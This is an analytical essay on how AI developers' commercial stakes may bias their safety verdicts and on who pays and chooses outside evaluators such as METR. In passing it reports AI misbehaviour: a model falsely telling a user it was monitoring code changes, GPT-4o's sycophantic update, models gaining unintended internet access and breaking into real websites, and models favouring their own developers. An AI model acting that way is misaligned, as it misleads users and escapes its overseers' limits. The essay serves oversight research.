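Anthropic's verdict was probably right, so the case shows how a developer handled its evidence, not that the release was dangerous. Several features of the survey resemble what we would expect from the research on auditors and advisers, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

| What Anthropic did | Why self-serving bias would predict it | Another explanation |
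|---|---|---|
| Relied on staff opinion instead of tests with pass marks | Ambiguity leaves more room for a convenient answer | The model had outgrown the tests |
| Questioned only the alarming answers again | People check unwelcome evidence harder | Several of those answers were inconsistent |
| Treated everything below 50% as "unlikely" | A coarse scale hides moderate doubts | Someone designed a quick survey for a different purpose |
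| Described the abilities as ones it didn't expect to see | People look for support for the conclusion they want | The designers sincerely expected this, and staff needed context |
| Counted a missing answer as a no | People fill gaps with the answer they hope for | Someone summarised the results carelessly |

All of these choices made the model look less capable. Careless mistakes should sometimes make a model look more capable, so a run of errors in one direction is some evidence of bias. However, METR was checking whether Anthropic had shown the risk to be low, so it was more likely to notice errors that understated the risk. Some of Anthropic's other choices made the model look more capable. Anthropic asked what the model could do after three more months of improvements, rather than what it could already do, and judged it by the best score any version had achieved during training.

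Deliberate bias is a poor explanation here. Anthropic itself published the five inconvenient answers, called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model", and warned that it couldn't tell how far the model was from the threshold. If it had wanted to mislead people, it could have reported only the final count.

We can't tell from this case whether financial incentives caused any of this, because nobody gave the same survey to researchers who knew the model equally well but had no equity in Anthropic. Some respondents may also have answered "unlikely" because they disliked the thought that software could replace their junior colleagues, a motive they would still have if Anthropic paid them entirely in cash. Time pressure could have mattered too, since Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it because they were short of time.

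Anthropic also had less at stake in the verdict than one might expect. A model that crossed the threshold needed security that Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided to write that argument anyway because the verdict was so uncertain, and planned to publish it shortly after the launch. Admitting that the model had crossed the threshold might therefore have delayed the launch, but probably not for long.

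### A new policy and a higher threshold

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that models would probably cross the threshold soon. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports are meant to be candid about the overall danger, even when a model adds little to what other companies' models already pose.

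Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued, the world could become less safe. Its February Risk Report therefore includes the benefits of staying at the frontier, such as showing that safety measures are practical and informing the world about AI. The argument may well be correct, but like Karnofsky's reasoning about a pause, it depends on a prediction that suits the company and that nobody can check. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, who thought that keeping the original commitments would probably have required Anthropic to pause development.

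The threshold for automated research also became harder to reach. Previously, a model would have crossed it by being able to replace entry-level researchers. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

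Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements. About the same share had given alarming answers about Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic did not go back to these respondents, which avoided the problem of selective follow-ups. But it still discounted their answers, writing that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue".

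The survey had also become less important. In the next few system cards, Anthropic relied more on its own experience of using the models.

| Model and month in 2026 | Survey of staff | Main reason for finding the threshold not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 16 people, with follow-ups to five | No remaining yes answers in the survey |
| Mythos Preview, April | 18 people, without follow-ups | The Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment, based on daily use |
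| Opus 4.8, May | None | Less capable than Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5, June | Not among the stated reasons | Daily use, and unpublished measures of research speed |
| Opus 5, July | Not among the stated reasons | Daily use, and partly published measures of research speed |

Daily use is valuable evidence, because people who work with a model for weeks notice failures that tests miss. Anthropic published examples to support its verdicts, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes how the model repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring code changes when nothing was monitoring them. But examples chosen to show a model's failures can't show how often it succeeds, and outsiders can't repeat a judgment that rests on one official's impressions.

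The evidence on research speed also needed interpretation. Mythos Preview's abilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. When Mythos 5 made a similar jump in June, Anthropic took it as a sign that progress was not accelerating further. Both readings are reasonable, and both supported the conclusion that the threshold hadn't been crossed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions another ambiguous figure, the Mythos Preview card's report that the model had made staff about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that making people more productive speeds up progress by much less, since extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

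### Criteria that changed as models improved

Criteria set in advance give less protection against bias if the developer can change them later. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists used a model to write instructions for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. In February 2026, after consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of carrying out the instructions in a laboratory.

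The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But two months later, users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have been a warning sign under the old criterion but not the new one. The old criterion may have been a poor one. None of the participants produced complete instructions, and Anthropic published the new figure before these results. Still, the case gives outsiders a reason to look at when a criterion changes as well as whether a model meets it.

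Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The earlier wording covered a model that could "significantly help" certain teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The new wording, in place by the Opus 4.8 card in May, covers a model that can stand in for the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic called this a clarification and thought its earlier verdicts would hold under either wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it narrowed the threshold, because a model might make such weapons easier to build in other ways.

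The next month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of the reworded threshold but had not crossed it. In one exercise, teams of general biologists had outperformed teams of specialists in the relevant field, and graders estimated that two days of work with the model matched 40 to 95 working days. But the model rarely produced approaches that experts considered new, and it tended to go along with flawed plans. Anthropic had no formula for weighing these findings against each other, so a biased reviewer could have reached the same verdict as an unbiased one.

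Mowshowitz thinks developers should generally honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. He accepts that a company sometimes learns its rules are too strict. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

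In May 2025, OpenAI gave an unusually clear account of a bad judgment it had made the month before. It had updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, began to withdraw it within days, and later admitted that it had made the wrong call.

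The testers had only a vague impression, while the user trial produced numbers. Those numbers partly measured how much people enjoyed the product, and OpenAI stood to profit from that enjoyment, so it could easily have found them more convincing than the testers' impression. But many careful organisations would also prefer measurements to hunches, and we know the testers were right only because the update failed. The decision also wasn't about a capability threshold. It most resembles Andersen's decision to keep Enron as a client, in which senior managers overruled specialists whose concerns were hard to quantify.

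OpenAI also got much better feedback than it would have for a rarer danger. Millions of people used the update, so the company learned of its mistake almost immediately and could reverse it.

### Decisions that went against commercial interest

Anthropic has also held back a product it could have sold. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos* that the company did not at first release Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser, which attackers could have exploited. Anthropic's policy did not require this decision, since the company had set no formal threshold for hacking ability. The only earlier example Mowshowitz gives of a model that its developer at first kept entirely from the public is GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in 2019.

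Fear of liability could explain part of Anthropic's restraint, because a wave of attacks would have damaged its business along with everyone else's. The restraint was also temporary. In June, Anthropic released a more capable model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and offered what it describes as the same underlying model more narrowly as Mythos 5. A careful company would delay a release until it had built protections, but so would a company that wanted to sell the model as soon as it could do so without disaster.

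Anthropic's delay of a training run to guard against theft also had a commercial cost, but a stolen model would have cost the company too.

Anthropic has not released Model 2, which its August 2026 Risk Report describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The company planned to use it only internally. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be specialised for Anthropic's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. The first and last reasons would serve the company's interests, so we shouldn't count the decision as a sacrifice without knowing more.

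Anthropic has also published findings that made it look worse. According to Mowshowitz, it disclosed that its models gained unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation, and broke into real websites in three incidents. He adds that Anthropic noticed only after similar events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. The late discovery is awkward for Anthropic because it relies partly on monitoring to argue that its models are safe. It later raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, changing it from "very low" to "low", and cited its uncertainty after these disclosures.

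The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic reported in its own protections. Someone planning an attack could probably have exploited it by getting a job at one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic had a model flag suspicious conversations. Its staff read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from its own teams or deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Disclosing the gap invited criticism, and Mowshowitz writes that he hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal so many of its mistakes.

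SiliconANGLE reports that in the August report, Anthropic still judged that its threshold for automated research had not been crossed, but wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Model 2 scored 62.8% on the company's test of how well models can substitute for its researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

These cases weaken any claim that commercial pressure decides everything, but they don't refute the narrower prediction that people with a stake will interpret ambiguous evidence leniently. Withholding Mythos Preview was costly, but the danger was unusually clear, because a security flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't. When the evidence was less clear, Anthropic admitted more doubt and published more unfavorable findings, but it still concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold. Self-serving bias would produce this pattern, but so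 would an unbiased company, since it would also act more firmly on clear evidence and the models may really have been below the threshold.

### Why nobody can count the cases

Counting the lenient and cautious decisions would not reliably show which are more common, because outsiders mostly know about the decisions that developers choose to describe. Suppose two companies each make 100 safety judgments, of which 20 are too lenient. The first publishes its reasoning for all 100, and critics find the 20. The second publishes its reasoning for only its ten soundest judgments, so critics find no errors and the company looks better, although both judged equally well.

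This may be why so many of the known cases involve Anthropic. METR could criticise the survey because Anthropic had published its results and then shared the questions. A developer that only announced that its model was safe would have given METR no survey answers to ask about. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review but allowed it to appear. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which agreed to take part, so it can't show how companies that didn't take part would have compared.

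Selective disclosure can also make a company look more cautious than it is. A developer has good reason to announce that it delayed a launch for safety, but little reason to disclose that it rejected a proposed delay. Commercial secrecy hides other evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it published only limited information about how much AI was speeding up its research "for competitive reasons", even though it was relying on measures of that speedup to show that its threshold hadn't been crossed.

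The sycophancy in OpenAI's update became public because users noticed it. A model that a company uses only internally, such as Model 2, has no outside users to notice when the company has misjudged it.

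## Who pays and chooses outside AI evaluators, 2025 and 2026

An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety case. It can check judgments in which the developer has a stake, but the developer usually decides whether anyone does so. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), companies volunteer for most outside evaluations or commission and pay for them, and control the terms either way. The company picks the evaluator, decides how much information and time to give it, often has some say over what the evaluator publishes, and decides whom to invite next time.

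An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on AI developers inviting it back, because it has much less to report without access to unreleased models and internal documents. Auditors are in a similar position, since much of what they stand to gain comes from future work rather than the current fee.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR worked under these terms when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and criticised the company's staff survey. The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with more of its evidence. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished review on 27 April.

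METR and Anthropic had a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic read the review before publication. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could say whether it had, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Because the process was a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. METR said it aimed to limit Anthropic's control to redactions.

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator may soften its criticism to get the review published. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR also published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests it wasn't afraid of a veto.

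The terms of outside reviews varied over the year. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each of four companies a private report, and the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose. The companies had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic still had a veto in October. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions, and expected different terms in future.

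| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February Risk Report | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Refuse to release non-public evidence | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted it |
| October review of Anthropic's section on misalignment | Redact or veto | Nothing |
| November assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

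### More access and more redactions

The November assessment was a much closer look. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, conducting about fifteen interviews and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use.

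This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The difference matters because Anthropic gives a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of what would cross its threshold for automated research.

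In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July. But it thought the models could plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then, while Anthropic had judged that they hadn't. This fits the prediction that people with a stake interpret ambiguous evidence more leniently than outsiders do. However, METR's team was at Anthropic until late October, so it may have seen evidence that Anthropic didn't have when writing the risk report.

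Outsiders can't easily tell which of them was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is legitimate, but it also suits the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know what they are taking on trust.

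Anthropic redacted nothing from the two reviews it could have vetoed, but those reviews relied much more on documents the company had prepared. There was more to redact when METR saw more of the company's secrets. Ending the veto therefore protects an evaluator's conclusions but doesn't let anyone else check them.

### What AEF-1 requires

METR and other evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, which published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. These are its main clauses on money, employment and ownership:

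| Clause | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Organisational or financial control of the evaluator by the developer it is evaluating | Forbids it |
| 2.3 | The evaluator's own policy on conflicts of interest | The evaluator must publish and follow one |
| 2.4 | Potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | The evaluator must disclose them |
| 2.4(3) | A competitor's equity stake in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose it |
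| 2.4(5) | Evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor | The evaluator must say whether there are any |

Of these clauses, only the one on control forbids a relationship outright. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum went further in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), saying that evaluators who work inside a company should have no other significant business with it and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Companies could redact only to protect a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time. Evaluators would also need funding that continued after an unflattering report.

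Anthropic could probably have made most of its November redactions under these conditions, but not permanently. The condition on other business may be harder to meet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of the company's evaluators. If Accenture also earns a lot from helping clients use Anthropic's models, it has a conflict of interest like that of an accounting firm that sells consulting to a company it audits.

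Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows how one member applies AEF-1. Transluce has done no paid evaluations and took no money directly from AI developers in 2025, but 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions. Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer if they work for it, or if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it.

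An evaluator funded by a developer's employees can lose much more by offending them than by lowering the developer's share price. Suppose an evaluator with an annual budget of $10 million gets 32% of it from Anthropic's employees. If a critical report cut Anthropic's share price by 5% and these donors gave 5% less, the evaluator would lose $160,000, or 1.6% of its budget. If the report offended the donors and they stopped giving, the evaluator would lose $3.2 million. Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so its percentages leave out former employees, who may still own shares.

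### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in November that the Forum's members are too close to the AI industry because they share staff with it and rely on charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He answered on 3 December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), and the Forum doesn't appear to have published a reply.

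Bak-Coleman objects that clause 2.4(5) covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation, and not those who have just left, have recently finished consulting for the developer or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during the November assessment, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have reported more than the question required.

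The research on rating agencies supports his concern, since credit analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join. But one METR employee's job talks don't show that METR's findings were biased. The assessment supported a less reassuring view of the threshold than Anthropic's.

Bak-Coleman also points out that the ban on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so a rival developer could control the evaluator, and the evaluator might then be too harsh. His example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule Goodfire out. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

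Bak-Coleman also imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister. The evaluator's father funds him through a charity and has been asked to invest in the company. The company offers the evaluator a job, and he fears that it won't invite him back if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts might catch some, but only if the evaluator recognises them as conflicts, which the bias blind spot makes less likely.

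The September letter calls for secure funding and protection from retaliation, which would partly address evaluators' fear of losing future work. Those protections wouldn't entitle an evaluator to be invited back, so a company could pay a critical evaluator in full and choose someone else for its next model.

The direction of any bias from donors is harder to predict. A donor with Anthropic shares may prefer reassuring findings, but a charity that fears human extinction may prefer alarming ones. If an evaluator is funded by both, the two pressures wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because they might affect different judgments. The evaluator could become too worried about AI in general and too trusting of the company it knows best.

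### The case for close ties

Evaluators would be less useful without access to confidential material. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators study the evidence and report their conclusions. METR needed this access to compare the public and private versions of the August report.

Evaluators also need to know how tests of advanced models go wrong, and many of the people who know this have worked for AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff. A strict rule against recent ties could replace a slightly biased expert with an impartial person who misses the danger. But Kalkar and colleagues also cite a warning that evaluators and company staff share friends and ideas about AI risk, and could form a "monoculture".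 A second evaluator with the same friends and ideas might repeat the first one's mistakes.

In Van Elten's experiment with students, close ties improved audits only when the auditors had real power over the manager. An AI evaluator usually has no power to stop a release.

### AI models that judge their own developer

Evaluators can use AI models to analyse data and grade tests, but those models often come from the companies they are evaluating. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of the free tokens Anthropic gave it for data analysis, so Anthropic's own models presumably helped to assess Anthropic. *Corporate Loyalty* found that some models favour their own developers when discussing them, but this favouritism may not extend to data analysis, where people can check the calculations. Researchers can test for it more easily in a model than in a person, because they can have the model grade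 the same transcript twice, changing only the developer's name, with no memory of the first grade. Evaluators could also remove the names and compare grades from several developers' models. These precautions would help little if a model recognised its developer's products by their style, or if all the models shared the same mistaken idea of what is safe.

### Which remedy removes which incentive

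The main proposals for making evaluators more independent address different incentives:

| Remedy | Incentive it removes or weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | The appeal of a conflict that would embarrass the evaluator | Conflicts that the evaluator accepts anyway |
| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job with the company soon after the evaluation, and loyalty to recent colleagues | Friendships, shared beliefs and more distant career hopes |
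| Pooled funding | The fear of losing one company's money | The company's choice of evaluator, and dependence on the industry as a whole |
| Assignment by a third party | The need to please the company to be chosen again | Biases shared by all qualified evaluators |
| Repeat checks by a second evaluator | The expectation that nobody will discover a slanted verdict | Sincere errors that both evaluators make |
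| Government testing | Dependence on companies for money and invitations | Political pressure, and the hope of a better-paid job in industry |

Assignment also prevents a problem that can arise even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators put the chance that a model is dangerous at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 12%, an average of 5%. If the company invites back only the two least worried, the average of the reports it receives falls to 1.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Disclosure wouldn't reveal this, because none of the evaluators has a conflict to disclose. Pooled funding wouldn't prevent it if the company still chose the evaluators.

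Cooling-off periods can also have drawbacks. The prospect of a job at a bank seems to have made some credit analysts more careful, and evaluators might also work harder to impress a future employer. A narrower rule would take an evaluator off a project as soon as she begins to discuss a job with the company. If she later joined the company, someone else could review her recent work, as US law requires for credit ratings.

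Gujarat's trial of pollution audits is the best evidence for assigning auditors, paying them centrally and repeating their checks. In that trial, a second technician could measure the same chimney again. A second AI evaluator, however, may have to interpret the same ambiguous evidence as the first, so a disagreement wouldn't show which of them was biased.

### Companies that pay without choosing

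Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar combination. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an independent administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A separate body would decide which evaluators were qualified. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto a repeat. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they evaluated.

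Under the proposal, an arbitrator would also decide whether a company had to share information it had refused to give an evaluator. An evaluator that still lacked the information could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company would gain less by withholding it. Evaluators can report this now, but they risk not being invited back.

As a precedent for this plan, Kalkar and colleagues cite the US audit regulator, which companies fund through compulsory fees. This shows how a government can collect the money, but the fees pay for the regulator, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies' fees to the US Food and Drug Administration are a closer match to the plan, because the agency decides whether a drug is safe and the company can't choose a different agency.

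Kalkar and Chowdhury have a stake in the proposal because they both work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and might receive money from such a fund. That doesn't make their criticism of the present system wrong. The administrator would also need protection from companies trying to influence its choices, since controlling it would be more valuable than controlling any one evaluator.

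Others have proposed less demanding arrangements. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers voluntarily pool money, starting with the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Such a fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but companies could stop contributing if they disliked the evaluators' findings.

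Anthropic could make a smaller change without new laws by letting the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, choose the outside evaluator. Management would then lose the power to replace a critical evaluator. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly gave independent directors the choice of auditor. The evaluator would still need management's cooperation to see the evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust could have requested an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not done so.

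### Industry bodies, rivals and governments

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in an essay. He wanted something similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokerage firms and gets its funding from them. Such a body could stop a developer from seeking out a lenient evaluator, but it would do less about interests that all developers share, such as avoiding tests that delay everyone's products.

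Elon Musk suggested instead that competitors test each other's models. A competitor has the expertise and would be glad to find a fault, so this would remove the incentive to be lenient. But the competitor might exaggerate faults to delay a rival, or go easy on the rival in the hope of the same treatment. The competitor would also see the rival's secrets, which Anthropic was unwilling to let METR publish.

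Some US states have started to write outside evaluation into law. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits from 2028 by auditors financially independent of them. The state hasn't specified who approves the auditors. California has created an official designation for evaluators but doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators.

A government can test models itself and require access to them, without needing a developer's invitation. The Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft European Union rules that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and have every level of access the developer gives its own employees. A government tester would still need experts, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that salary caps and political changes can weaken public bodies.

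### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a completely independent evaluator achieves little if the company ignores its findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

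The true rate of inaction is probably lower. A response counted only if the company publicly attributed it to the finding, so a company that quietly fixed a problem would appear to have done nothing. Companies may keep quiet because describing a fix could help attackers, or because they don't want to admit that an outsider found the fault. But when a company doesn't disclose a fix, the public can't tell whether the evaluation worked.

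Governments rarely made companies act either. The Belfer Center found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings it could trace, but only one case involved binding action. Changing who pays and chooses evaluators would make their findings more trustworthy but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that companies should also have to fix the faults evaluators find. If a finding could delay a release, however, companies would have more to gain from influencing the evaluator, so the rules on who pays and chooses evaluators would matter more.
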